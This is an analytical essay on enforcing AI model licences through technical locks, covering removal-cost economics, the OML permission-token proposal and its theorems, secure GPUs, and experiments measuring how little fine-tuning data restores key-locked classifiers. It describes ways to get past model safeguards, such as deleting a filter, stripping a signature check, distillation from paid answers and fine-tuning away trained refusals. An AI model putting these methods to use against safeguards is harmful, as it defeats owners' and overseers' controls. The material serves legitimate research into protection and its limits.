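# Circumventing AI model licence restrictions: what removal costs and when the cost deters

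## What a model licence restricts, and what it means to enforce it by cost

An AI model licence sets the terms on which a developer lets other people use its trained model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can enforce those terms by cutting off customers who break them. The developer of an open-weight model cannot, because anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use. Some researchers and companies therefore want to build the restriction into the model itself, so that a downloaded copy works only within the terms of its licence. They claim that nobody can remove the restriction without a large expense, such as further training on a large dataset. That expense deters people only if it exceeds what they would gain by removing the restriction.

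### Weights and what people do with them

A language model predicts the next piece of text by turning the user's text into numbers and combining them with a fixed set of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists an open version of Alibaba's Qwen model with 2.4 trillion weights. To train a model from scratch, a developer starts with random weights, runs the model over an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights a little whenever a prediction is wrong. Anyone who has a copy of the finished weights can avoid the expense of training.

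Most developers of "open" models publish the weights but not the training code and data, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out, so these models are open-weight but not open-source. The weights are enough to run a model and sell access to it. Soon after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) counted seven providers offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Most charged $3 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one).

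The holder of the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and it costs little compared with training from scratch because the model has already learned most of what it needs. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites the case of GPT-J, an open model that somebody fine-tuned on posts from the forum 4chan and then used to post there. Distillation instead trains a second model to reproduce the outputs of the first. It requires only those outputs, which a paying customer of a hosted model also receives, and it produces a different set of weights.

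### Fees, forbidden uses and forbidden adaptation

Licences restrict three quite different things, and a person who gets round the restriction gains something different in each case.

Some terms concern payment. Under the Kimi K3 licence, a company that sells access to language models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve months, "must enter into a separate agreement" with Moonshot AI before any commercial use. The licence doesn't specify a fee, and it exempts purely internal use. A hosting company that ignored the clause would have the same model as a paying competitor, so it would gain at most the fee it avoided, provided that Moonshot is willing to sell.

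Other terms forbid particular uses. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to follow an acceptable use policy, a separate list of prohibited purposes that Meta "incorporated by reference" into the contract. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct prohibitions. Twenty-six developers explicitly banned disinformation or misinformation, and 26 banned harassment or abuse, but only seven named weapons. Developers do not sell permission for the uses they prohibit, so a user who wants one must find another model or do without. This means no fee caps the gain from removing the restriction. That gain may be very large, or close to nothing if another model works as well.

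The remaining terms forbid adaptation. NVIDIA's Community Model License bars licensees from using its models, or their outputs, to "develop or improve any other AI models" without written approval, which rules out distillation into a model outside the NVIDIA family. xAI's licence has a similar ban on training other general-purpose models, though it lets users fine-tune xAI's own. A violator saves whatever it would have cost to build an equivalent model from weights or data free of the restriction.

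A single licence can combine these restrictions. ScanCode LicenseDB's *exaone ai model 1.2 nc* reproduces the licence for EXAONE, a family of models from the Korean company LG. The licence requires a separate agreement for commercial exploitation. It also prohibits using the model or its output to build competing models, and bans any attempt to circumvent "technological protection measures".

Chae and colleagues examined the licences and model cards (each model's descriptive page) of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, as of 11 January 2026. Only 106 models, or 21.2%, referred to an acceptable use policy. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let anyone use, alter and resell the work, covered 61.4%.

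The lower figure, 21.2%, understates the share of popular models with some restriction, by an amount that nobody seems to have measured. Chae and colleagues left out Alibaba's Qwen models, 19.2% of the sample, because Alibaba publishes a usage policy for them but does not mention it in the model cards or licences. Including Qwen would raise the share to about 40%. They also counted only use policies, not terms on fees or adaptation. For instance, they classed ten models under an open licence from NVIDIA as permissive. Yet under NVIDIA's Open Model License Agreement, last modified in October 2025, a licensee automatically loses all rights to a model if they bypass a safety guardrail, encryption or authentication mechanism without replacing it with a similar one. A newer agreement, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April, has no such clause.

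Licence terms also change. Brand and Lambert report that by September 2026 Google and Meta had both switched to Apache 2.0, while several of the strongest Chinese developers had moved to more restrictive licences. Zhipu, which had published earlier GLM models under the MIT licence, now requires hosting companies with revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Meta requires a separate licence for Llama 4 above 700 million monthly users. Such thresholds are aimed at a handful of large, visible companies, whereas a use policy applies to everyone who downloads the model, most of whom the developer will never hear of.

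### Words and barriers

A computer runs a model file the same way whether or not its owner has agreed to the licence clauses above. Whether a court would enforce those clauses is a separate, unsettled question. Henderson and colleagues class licences, export controls and user vetting as structural mechanisms. They distinguish these from technical strategies, which change the model so that it is harder to misuse even for someone who has the weights. The need for technical strategies became clear in 2023, when Meta released its first Llama model only to applicants who accepted its terms and somebody leaked the weights on BitTorrent.

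Technical barriers include locks and safeguards. A lock is a change to the model meant to make it useless, or costly to alter, without the owner's permission. A safeguard is training or software that keeps the model from producing certain outputs, whoever is asking. Klyman distinguishes written terms from safeguards by whose behaviour they govern. An acceptable use policy applies to the user, and a "model behavior policy" applies to the model. Developers often enforce the acceptable use policy through the model behavior policy, by training the model to decline prohibited requests.

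Barriers differ enormously in strength. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter that replaced offensive pictures with a blank one. Because the filter was a separate piece of code, Henderson and colleagues note, users could delete it in a few lines, and one Reddit tutorial promised removal in five seconds. Although the restriction was technical, breaking it took hardly more effort than breaking a written term. Knowing that a model has a lock or a safeguard therefore tells us little unless we also know what it costs to get past it.

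### What removal costs

Removal cost is the minimum an actor must spend to get the model working at a stated quality without the restriction. Henderson and colleagues describe raising the "compute, data, and talent" that misuse requires. Removal cost also includes time and lost quality.

- **Data.** Fine-tuning needs examples. The developer of an open-weight model has usually kept its own training data, so the remover must collect examples, buy them or generate them with another model.
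- **Computing.** The bill includes the failed attempts. When Henderson and colleagues tested their own method for blocking a task, they allowed the simulated adversary 50 fine-tuning runs with different settings in each search.
- **Skill.** Somebody has to know what to try. This part of the cost can collapse once a competent person publishes a tool or an already unlocked copy.
- **Time.** A company that needs six months to unlock a model has gone without it for six months, and by then competes with people who use newer ones.
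- **Lost quality.** The unlocked copy may be worse than the original. One can either hold quality fixed and count the extra spending needed to restore it, or accept the worse copy and count the shortfall as a cost. Counting both would charge the remover twice.

The definition uses the least cost because an actor will look for the cheapest method. If one method removes a lock for $100,000 in an experiment, the removal cost is at most $100,000, since another method may be cheaper. Published figures for the strength of a lock are therefore upper bounds, and their accuracy depends on how thoroughly researchers searched for cheaper attacks.

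There is also a ceiling on what any lock can achieve, and the measure that Henderson and colleagues propose makes it visible. They ask how much computing the published weights save a person who wants to reach some level of performance p on the blocked task:

saving at p = C(random weights, p) − C(published weights, p)

Here C is the computing needed to get from that starting point to p using the methods available to the adversary. Ordinary open weights save a lot of computing. A perfect block reduces that saving to zero, at which point, in the paper's words, the adversary "would rather start from scratch". Making the block any stronger adds nothing, since nobody would bother with the locked model. The paper also defines a parallel measure for data, which compares the performance reached from the two starting points with the same number of examples.

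The ceiling can be very low, as the experiment itself showed. The researchers wanted to stop a small language model from being turned into a classifier that infers a person's gender from a professional biography. With the original data, a model with random weights learned to do this with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so there was almost nothing for a block to protect. They had to replace all the pronouns with "they" to make the task hard enough to be worth blocking. Training a model from scratch for general conversation or programming is extremely expensive, so the ceiling for those tasks is far higher, and the cheapest way round a block is more likely to be a different open-weight model.

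### When the cost deters one user

Suppose that a user values the unrestricted model at V. Removal costs R. With probability p the owner catches the user, who then loses L in damages, legal fees, lost business or a forfeited deposit. Let B be the net value of the best lawful option, where "lawful" means only that the user breaks no term of the model's licence. The user is better off leaving the restriction in place when

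R + p × L > V − B

The product p × L is the expected penalty. The idea goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), which argued that a would-be offender weighs the gain from an offence against the likelihood and severity of punishment. Multiplying the two is exact for a user who is indifferent to risk, but a cautious company will give more weight to a small chance of a ruinous lawsuit. For open-weight models p tends to be low because, as Chae and colleagues observe, developers often lack practical means to monitor what happens to a model after download. If p is close to zero, deterrence has to come almost entirely from the removal cost.

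B is the best of three things: paying the owner, if the owner sells permission; using a substitute; or going without, which is worth zero. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places in the weekly ranking on the marketplace OpenRouter, and that most corporate work does not need the smartest model available. For a user with routine work, then, V − B may be small, and a modest removal cost may be enough to deter removal. But deterring removal does less for an owner who wants to prevent a harmful use. Henderson and colleagues write that malicious actors can simply turn to an equally capable unrestricted model if one exists. The harm then happens even though nobody removes the restriction.

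In this invented example, a company would gain $500,000 a year from a locked model. The owner charges $200,000 for permission, so paying leaves $300,000. A free but somewhat less capable substitute is worth $380,000. Unlocking the model would cost $60,000. The company estimates a 10% chance of being caught and a $400,000 loss if it is, so the expected penalty is $40,000. The table shows this base case and four variations, each changing only what the first column describes.

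| Situation | Best lawful option (B) | Gain from removal (V − B) | Removal cost plus expected penalty | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Substitute, $380,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 | Unlocks the model |
| Unlocking costs twice as much | Substitute, $380,000 | $120,000 | $160,000 | Uses the substitute |
| Owner cuts the fee to $80,000 | Paying, $420,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 | Pays |
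| Substitute improves to $450,000 | Substitute, $450,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | Uses the substitute |
| Use forbidden at any price, no substitute | Going without, $0 | $500,000 | $100,000 | Unlocks the model |

This assumes a company acting alone; users who share one unlocked copy can also share the cost of making it. Doubling the cost of unlocking stops the company from violating the licence, but it then uses the substitute and the owner still earns nothing. Only the lower fee makes the company a customer. If the owner refuses permission at any price and no other model will do, unlocking and the penalty would together have to cost the company more than five times as much to deter it.

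## The OML proposal: a model that works only with the owner's permission

The claim that escaping a licence takes expensive fine-tuning comes from a proposal for a model format called OML, for Open, Monetizable and Loyal. Anyone could download an OML model and run it on their own machine, but it would answer an input properly only if the owner had approved that input. Cheng, Contente and colleagues introduced the format in *OML* (2024) and have since rewritten the paper with new definitions and theorems. In *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025), Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath use the phrase "seeming impossibility" for a model that is openly accessible yet owned and governed by the community behind it.

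### Three wordings of the claim

In the November 2024 version, Cheng and colleagues write that users cannot get around the owner's rights without "major expenses", such as fine-tuning the model on "a significant amount of data", but they do not say how much. In their 2025 position paper, they refer to "prohibitive computational expense" and say their goal is that the cost of a successful attack "significantly outweighs the value derived". In the latest version, they describe a permission check embedded so deeply in the model that removing it is "computationally equivalent to retraining the model from scratch".

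These wordings imply very different costs, since fine-tuning is far cheaper than training from scratch. No lock can make circumvention cost more than retraining, so the claim has moved from an unspecified expense to the largest one possible. The position paper comes closest to addressing whether the expense would deter anyone, because it compares the cost with the attacker's gain, but that comparison needs figures for both.

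Under the 2024 version, an "open" model must also let its users fine-tune it locally. Fine-tuning must therefore be cheap for a paying customer but prohibitively expensive for a violator who uses it to remove the permission check from the same file. The latest version mostly avoids this conflict by narrowing what "open" means. It compares an OML model to a compiled program, which people can run without seeing how it works. *OML*, Cheng's (2025) slides for a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, likewise defines "open" as open-access, as opposed to open-weight, though another slide still lists fine-tuning among the users' abilities.

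### Sentient's interest in the format

According to Cheng, OML first appeared in September 2024 as the research white paper of "the Crypto-AI startup Sentient". Wamda's *UAE's Sentient Labs secures $85 million Seed round* (2024) names Sandeep Nailwal, Pramod Viswanath and Himanshu Tyagi as the founders of Sentient Labs, and all three co-wrote the OML paper. Six of the twelve authors on the latest version list the Sentient Foundation as an affiliation, and the others are at Princeton, the University of Washington and the University of Illinois.

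The company's investors expect the permission system to bring in revenue. Bloomberg's *AI-Crypto Startup Raises $85 Million in Deal Led by Thiel’s Fund* (2024) reported that Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's firm, led the investment together with two cryptocurrency funds. In The Block's *Top VCs reveal why they invested $85 million in AI-crypto startup Sentient*, one backer explains that users would pay to use the models, with a signed cryptographic message as verification. The 2024 statement about what the format "guarantees" therefore came from people with a product to build. It deserves the same scrutiny as any vendor's security claim, although a commercial interest does not make a theorem false. The authors are fairly candid about the weaknesses of each design, and much of the criticism below is their own.

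### How permission works

An OML model needs a permission token, a piece of data that is valid for only one input. Suppose a hospital wants the model to summarise a patient's record, x.

1. The hospital's computer turns x into a code, h(x). This can be a cryptographic commitment, which is tied to x but does not reveal it.
2. The hospital sends h(x) to the owner. If the owner approves, it combines h(x) with a secret key k and returns the token p = σ(h(x), k), where σ is the rule for making tokens.
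3. The hospital runs the locked model on the record and the token together.

Each record needs its own token, so the owner can charge for every answer, as the operator of a hosted model does. Cheng points out that with ordinary open weights, a single authorisation gives the user unlimited use.

Cheng and colleagues set four conditions that an ideal format must meet. Write M for the original model and M_oml for the locked one.

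- **Authorisation.** Users submit h(x) and, if the owner approves, receive the token for x.
- **Fidelity.** With a valid token, the answer of M_oml differs from that of M by at most a small amount, ε_utility.
- **Protection.** With an invalid token, the answer differs from that of M by more than ε_robust, which is larger than ε_utility.
- **Overhead.** Running M_oml with a valid token takes at most (1 + ε_overhead) times as much computing as running M.

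The protection condition requires only that people without permission get worse answers, which can still be useful. The 2024 version gives the example of a locked GPT-4 that works about as well for them as the older GPT-3. This may make a lock easier to build, but it also lets every violator use the weaker model for free. The owner can sell permission only if the full model is sufficiently better than both the weaker model and the substitutes on the market.

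The authorisation step also works better for some licence terms than for others. An owner can collect a fee knowing only that somebody made a request, but to enforce a list of forbidden uses, the owner has to know what the request was, which the commitment hides. Cheng and colleagues list private local use and the enforcement of safety policies as benefits of the format. In the simple version of the scheme, an owner has to choose between them or find a way to check a request without reading it.

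### Why a check in front of the model fails

The obvious way to build such a model is to put a digital signature check in front of it. The owner signs h(x) with the secret key, and the downloaded program contains a public key that can verify signatures but not produce them. The program runs M if the signature is valid and otherwise returns nothing.

Forging the signature is infeasible in practice, but a user can remove the check instead. The file contains the original model M, complete and unaltered, and the check is separate code on the user's own computer. Cheng and colleagues call the check "trivially removable". Removing it takes no data and almost no computing, and leaves the user with M at full quality. The filter on Stable Diffusion failed in the same way.

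The OML proposal's remedy is "verifier entanglement", in which the owner must build the check into the model's calculations so thoroughly that removing it destroys what the model has learned. The term describes a goal, and whether anyone can achieve it depends on the construction.

### Two security requirements

Cheng and colleagues define two games between the owner and an attacker to specify what a construction must withstand. In both, the attacker has the complete locked file, can inspect and alter it at will, and can obtain valid tokens for up to N inputs, as an ordinary customer could.

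In the first game, *model extraction*, the attacker must produce a stand-alone model M′ that needs no tokens. The referee then draws an input the attacker has not used, and the attacker wins if the answer from M′ is within ε_utility of the answer from M. The format is extraction-resistant if no attacker with computing time t and N answers has more than a stated small probability of winning.

In the second game, *permission forgery*, the attacker leaves the locked model in place and must forge a token that makes it answer a new input properly. The signature check described above would withstand attempts to forge signatures, but an attacker would win the extraction game against it immediately.

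These definitions have two gaps as tests of deterrence. First, they measure the attack in computing time and answers, which someone must still convert into money. Second, they count an attack as successful only if the copy is as faithful as an authorised answer, to within ε_utility. An attacker whose copy falls slightly short of that loses the game but may still have a valuable model, so a format could satisfy the definition even if its users could obtain a copy 95% as good.

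### What the three theorems establish

The first theorem shows that no OML scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing and unlimited authorised answers. Such an attacker could submit every possible input and record the outputs in a table, which would do everything the model does. This attack would be far too expensive to carry out on a language model, so the theorem does not count against a lock meant only to make circumvention costly. But any protection has to rely on limits to the attacker's computing, authorised answers or money.

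The second theorem gives conditions under which protection is possible. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs a scrambled version came from, provided the two are similar in size and always give the same outputs. If this kind of obfuscation exists for the relevant class of models, and if nobody can forge the tokens, then there is an OML construction that meets both security requirements. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2021 construction of such obfuscation, by the cryptographers Jain, Lin and Sahai, that rests on well-founded assumptions, but they also write that the technique has severe problems of scale and performance. The theorem shows that this kind of lock could exist in principle, but it doesn't provide a way to build one for a large language model.

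The third theorem concerns an attacker who ignores the lock and learns the model from paid answers. This is distillation in mathematical form. The attacker starts with a family of candidate models that includes M, collects N authorised answers to randomly drawn inputs, and picks the candidate that fits them best. The attacker succeeds, with probability at least 1 − δ, in getting a copy whose average squared error is at most ε, if

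N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d is the pseudo-dimension of the family, a measure of its flexibility. It is roughly the largest number of inputs for which the family contains a candidate for each possible pattern of high and low answers. C is a constant independent of the other quantities.

Under this formula, when d is large, an attacker needs about twice as many answers to copy a model from a family twice as flexible. Halving the permitted error requires four times as many. If d is one million, for example, the attacker needs about 100 million × C answers for a permitted error of 0.1 and 400 million × C for 0.05. Requiring near-certain success adds very little to the number, because δ enters only through a logarithm. The exponent on ε depends on the task. Cheng and colleagues note that for a model that only sorts inputs into two classes, the number grows roughly with 1/ε, so halving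 the error a little more than doubles the answers needed.

The theorem proves that C exists but does not give its value, so multiplying N by the price of an answer does not yield a known removal cost. Suppose the owner in the same invented example, with an error of 0.1, charges a tenth of a cent per answer. The attacker would need one million answers and pay $1,000 if C is 0.01, but would need ten billion and pay $10 million if C is 100. The value of d for a real language model is also unknown.

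Cheng and colleagues conclude that an owner must keep the number of authorised answers below a cap of the same form. Exceeding the cap lets this attack succeed, but staying below it does not make the model safe, because another attacker may need fewer answers. The attacker in the theorem learns only from answers and ignores the downloaded file, which might reveal the model's structure and many of its weights. The cap is therefore an upper bound on the number of answers an attacker needs, just as the published removal costs discussed earlier are upper bounds. It also leaves out the computing needed to find the best-fitting candidate.

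A cap on answers is also commercially awkward, because the owner earns money by selling them. Even if the owner limited each customer to a safe number, a hundred customers could pool the answers they had bought.

### Four ways to build it

Cheng and colleagues discuss four constructions that require permission before the model answers. The table shows the burden each places on an honest user and what someone without permission would have to do to get around it.

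| Construction | Cost to an honest user | What a violator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Software obfuscation | Little extra computing | Reverse-engineer the program |
| Secure hardware | Little extra computing, but a compatible processor | Break the hardware's protection, or learn the model from paid answers |
| Homomorphic encryption | 1,000 to 100,000 times the computing | Break the encryption, or learn the model from paid answers |
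| Hybrid | Depends on how much of the model the owner encrypts | Reverse-engineer one part and learn the other from paid answers |

**Obfuscation** scrambles the program so that the signature check is hard to find. The owner can rename components, add useless layers and false branches, and feed the check's result into the network's arithmetic, so that a failed check corrupts the calculation instead of stopping it. Unlike the obfuscation in the second theorem, this practical kind is not backed by a proof. Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to break it eventually. Removing the check takes mainly skilled labour and time, and may not require fine-tuning data. A successful attacker gets the original model at full quality, because the scrambling preserves what the program does for authorised users. One competent team could then share the result with everybody else.

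**Secure hardware** keeps the weights secret even from the computer's owner. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that runs a program in isolation, so the rest of the machine cannot read its memory. The user downloads an encrypted model that can be decrypted only inside this environment, after remote attestation confirms that the program there is the one the model owner supplied. The user passes in x and the token and gets back only the answer. The protection depends on the hardware and its vendor, and Cheng and colleagues mention side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as memory use, as a continuing concern.

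**Fully homomorphic encryption** allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The owner encrypts all the weights, the user runs the encrypted model, and the result is unreadable until the owner gives permission by decrypting it. Breaking the encryption would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. Cheng puts the overhead at around 1,000 times with the best current software, and Cheng and colleagues give a range of 1,000 to 100,000. An answer that normally takes one second would take about 17 minutes at the lower figure and 28 hours at the higher one, and both clearly violate the overhead condition. The encryption also works on whole numbers, so the owner has to round the weights and may lose some accuracy. In the basic design, the user has to upload the input in readable form and so loses the privacy that is one of the main reasons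 for running a model locally.

**The hybrid**, which the authors call Melange, tries to avoid that expense by dividing the model in two. The owner encrypts one part or places it in secure hardware, and protects the larger remainder by obfuscation. An attacker has to reverse-engineer the remainder and rebuild the protected part from paid answers. For this second task Cheng and colleagues give a formula:

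total cost = cost per query × number of queries + computing for training

This construction comes closer than the others to the original claim about data and fine-tuning, since the attacker would have to collect a dataset and train on it, and the owner sets the price of each query. But once the attacker has restored the rest of the model, the number of queries needed depends only on the protected part. Making that part smaller reduces the overhead for honest users but, by the logic of the third theorem, also reduces the number of answers needed to copy it. Cheng describes the essence of OML as using a "very small portion" of the computing to secure the whole model, and the attacker is likely to pay least when the protected part is that small.

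Cheng concludes that model creators would find the four constructions impractical because they sacrifice so much convenience and speed. As a partial solution, he suggests that the creator serve the model from a central server as usual and publish the OML version only for settling disputes. A customer who suspected the creator of delivering a worse model than promised could run the OML version and compare. That may be useful, but everyday requests would still go to the creator's server.

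### Secure graphics processors are already on sale

The objection to secure hardware is out of date. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), but the 2024 version of *OML* says secure environments were commercially available only on ordinary central processors, which are too slow for them. Cheng repeated in 2025 that secure GPUs were not yet on sale.

Processors with a secure mode were on sale before the first OML paper appeared. McDowell (2024), in *NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing*, reported on 30 April that NVIDIA had made the secure mode of its H100 processor generally available that week. Customers can also rent secure virtual machines with H100s on Microsoft's Azure cloud, as Su announced in *Now in General Availability*. NVIDIA has since released a mode that protects a server with eight H100 or H200 processors, enough for much larger models. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions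 Release Notes* also list a secure mode for a single B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, as generally available. The company markets the technology for protecting AI intellectual property, one of four uses named in its *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing*.

This makes secure hardware the most practical of the four constructions for a large model, though not everyone can use it. The GPU modes also need a central processor with a matching security feature from AMD or Intel. These are data-centre machines, so the design suits a hospital group or a bank better than someone with a gaming computer. The eight-GPU mode leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted to gain speed. That may be acceptable in a cloud company's locked building, but it is more worrying when the person to be kept out owns the server and can open it.

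Secure hardware also means that the user receives encrypted weights and can inspect or fine-tune them only in ways that the owner's program allows. The model is local and private, but it is not open-weight in the sense used so far. Homomorphic encryption has the same consequence. Both methods enforce a licence by withholding the unencrypted weights, so the cost of fine-tuning a downloaded copy does not matter.

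### How much of the expense claim is established

The strongest wording, that removing the check is equivalent to retraining from scratch, is part of Cheng and colleagues' definition of an OML transformation, and none of the three theorems derives it. If someone could easily remove a format's check, the format would not qualify as ideal OML. The 2024 sentence about fine-tuning also describes what the format is supposed to guarantee, and it comes before any choice of construction.

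They prove the narrower claim that a construction exists that resists both kinds of attack. The proof assumes tokens that nobody can forge and a form of obfuscation that is far too slow for real models. The security of homomorphic encryption likewise rests on standard cryptographic assumptions. The third theorem favours the attacker, since it puts an upper limit on how many answers are needed to copy the model. None of these results includes a figure for the data or money needed to remove a lock by fine-tuning.

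In OML 1.0, the working system that Cheng and colleagues tested, a host agrees to get permission for each query, but nothing in the model stops a host that skips this step. The system relies on fingerprints and forfeited deposits to punish the violation later, which is why Cheng labels it OML "without Loyalty". Secure GPUs exist as products, but that does not show that a complete OML system works on them. Cheng and colleagues expect the full format to take years of research, and compare the task to the decades of work on practical homomorphic encryption.

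The claim about fine-tuning holds only if the lock is in the weights, where training could in principle remove it. Cheng considers training a network to require a token and finds a dilemma. Networks learn by small adjustments, so they cannot learn to check an ordinary digital signature, which becomes invalid if a single bit changes. They could learn to respond to a smoother signal, but an attacker could then learn to counterfeit it.

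## Networks locked with a secret key: how much data restores them

Researchers have been locking image classifiers (networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes) with a learnable signal of this kind since at least 2020. The experiments use small networks and simple tasks, but they measure how much data a person without the key needs to get a locked model working again, a question the OML proposal leaves open.

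### How a key gets into a classifier

A key-locked classifier is designed to perform well only with a secret key. In *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) apply the key to the pictures. They cut each picture into blocks of M × M pixels. A colour pixel consists of three numbers, so a block holds 3 × M × M numbers, and the key is an order in which to rearrange them. The owner trains the network only on rearranged pictures. A customer with the key rearranges each new picture in the same way, while anyone without it feeds the network pictures unlike those it was trained on. Blocks of 2 × 2 pixels allow 12! possible keys, about 479 million, and blocks of 4 × 4 allow 48!, a number with 62 digits. The same key works for every picture, whereas an OML token is valid for only one input.

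AprilPyone and Kiya tested the lock on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. An unlocked network scored 95.45%. With 4 × 4 blocks, the locked network scored 92.26% with the right key, 20.01% with a wrong one and 27.11% on ordinary pictures. Larger blocks make a wrong key less useful, but they also reduce accuracy with the right key. With 8 × 8 blocks, the network scored 14.98% with a wrong key and 86.98% with the right one.

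*Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020) applies the secret key to the weights instead. The owner trains the network normally, derives a separate key for each weight from one master key, and encrypts each weight with a substitution table from AES, a widely used encryption standard. The user must supply the master key with every query. With a wrong key, the weights decrypt to nonsense and the network does no better than guessing.

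A third place for the secret is inside the calculation. A network works in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, h, to the next. Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, changes these numbers at two points in the network:

h′ = h × (1 + γ tanh(k))

Here k is the key, also a list of numbers. The function tanh squeezes each number to between −1 and 1, and γ sets the strength of the effect. The owner chooses m secret directions, and any mixture of them is a valid key. A random list is almost never close to a valid key. For a list with d entries, on average (d − m)/d of its squared length lies outside the secret directions, which is 99.2% for m = 8 and d = 1,000.

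Yan found that a network trained only with valid keys may learn to ignore them. On CIFAR-10, one such network scored 90.4% with a valid key and 90.1% with an invalid one. Adding an eleventh class, "reject", and training the network to choose it whenever the key was wrong reduced accuracy with an invalid key to zero, while accuracy with a valid key stayed at 90.3%. The network therefore learns to refuse but keeps its ability to classify, so more training may undo the refusal.

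### Tests that ration the attacker's data

AprilPyone and Kiya tried to break their own lock by fine-tuning. They gave the attacker 100, 500 or 1,000 of the 50,000 labelled pictures the owner had used, and 30 epochs (passes through the data). The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

| Block size | With the right key | Attacker with 100 pictures | 500 pictures | 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
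| 2 × 2 | 94.70 | 18.59 | 34.44 | 46.45 |
| 4 × 4 | 92.26 | 13.33 | 30.54 | 45.46 |
| 8 × 8 | 86.98 | 12.57 | 33.08 | 40.22 |

They concluded that the method is robust against fine-tuning by an adversary who has a small subset of the training data. The limit to a small subset matters because the claim under test is that removing a lock takes a large dataset. Stopping the experiment at 1,000 pictures assumes that the attacker cannot get more, when the experiment should measure how much data the attacker needs. Accuracy was still rising steeply at 1,000 pictures.

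The attack was also a poor one, because it retrained the network to accept a forged key, which someone who wants a working classifier doesn't need. With 2 × 2 blocks, the locked network scored 34.39% on ordinary pictures before any fine-tuning, so an attacker who fine-tuned it on 100 pictures to accept a forged key ended up with a worse model than the one they started with.

*A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2021) is a follow-up by the same two researchers, with one name in a different order. They tested six versions of the lock and gave the attacker more data, up to 10,000 pictures, or a fifth of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's accuracy rose from 41–55% with 1,000 pictures to 83–87% with 10,000, compared with 91–93% with the right keys. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, it rose from 10–30% to 55–61%, compared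 with 68–73% with the right keys.

They again concluded that the lock was robust, because the attacker could not use the model "to full capacity". By that standard, any shortfall counts as a success for the owner, as it does in the OML extraction game. But a customer might accept a shortfall if the fee were high enough. With the pixel-shuffling lock, accuracy was 86.31% without a key and 92.58% with one, a difference of about six points. One of the six versions was also much weaker against a different attack, in which the researchers estimated the key and reached 80.97% on CIFAR-10 without retraining the network.

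Results for the same lock can differ widely between papers. In *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (2021), AprilPyone and Kiya moved the shuffling from the picture to the network's intermediate results and retested the old 2 × 2 lock for comparison. With 1,000 pictures and 30 epochs, the attacker reached 78.01% against the old lock, compared with 46.45% in the 2020 paper. They do not explain the difference, but their description of the attack no longer mentions a forged key, which may account for it. Fine-tuning on 100 pictures broke one version of the new lock, with the shuffling near the end of the network, and brought its score to 87.43%. The same version scored only 73.28% after fine-tuning on 500, so individual figures in these tables are probably noisy.

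Deep-Lock did best in these early tests. When Alam and colleagues gave the attacker 10% of the training data, the model's accuracy never rose above guessing on any of three datasets. They report that the same share of data had restored networks locked with an earlier method, HPNN, to 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 78.53% on CIFAR-10. They too concluded that their lock is robust against fine-tuning after fixing the attacker's amount of data in advance.

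### Fifty handwritten digits

Yan's removal test differs in one important respect. Next to each result for the attacker, it gives the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on the same labelled samples. The attacker had the weights but did not know the secret directions, the strength of the effect or where in the network the key applied. Ten epochs of fine-tuning produced these accuracies:

| Labelled samples | Locked network after fine-tuning | Network trained from scratch | Difference in percentage points |
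|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.9% | 64.8% | 33.1 |
| 100 | 98.7% | 72.3% | 26.4 |
| 500 | 98.8% | 88.9% | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 93.4% | 5.6 |
| 5,000 | 99.1% | 96.9% | 2.2 |

With a valid key, the network scored 99.0%, so 50 samples, about five per class, recovered nearly all of its performance, and 1,000 recovered all of it. Adjusting only the last layer worked as well as retraining the whole network, because the network could still classify and the attacker only had to remove its refusals.

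The dataset is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and one of the easiest tests in machine learning. In Yan's experiments without any training to refuse, a small network scored about 99.3% on it whether or not it had a key. Yan tested removal only on MNIST, so the figure of 50 samples is specific to a very easy task. A harder task would probably need more samples.

How secure the lock looks depends on the attack. In the same paper, Yan also tried a less successful method, keeping only the early part of the locked network and training a new ending for it. This did worse than training from scratch at every sample size (58.8% against 64.8% with 50 samples, for example), so this attack alone would have made the lock look perfect.

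Yan concludes that the method does not withstand leaked weights combined with a little labelled data. He recommends it for restricting access to models that stay under the owner's control, together with query limits and regular key changes. The method is therefore ruled out for enforcing the licence of an open-weight model.

### Training from scratch as the yardstick

An attacker's final accuracy has two sources, the knowledge left in the locked weights and the knowledge in the attacker's own data. The from-scratch baseline separates them, as in the measure for data that Henderson and colleagues propose. For n labelled samples, the benefit of having the locked file is

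g(n) = accuracy after fine-tuning the locked network − accuracy after training from scratch

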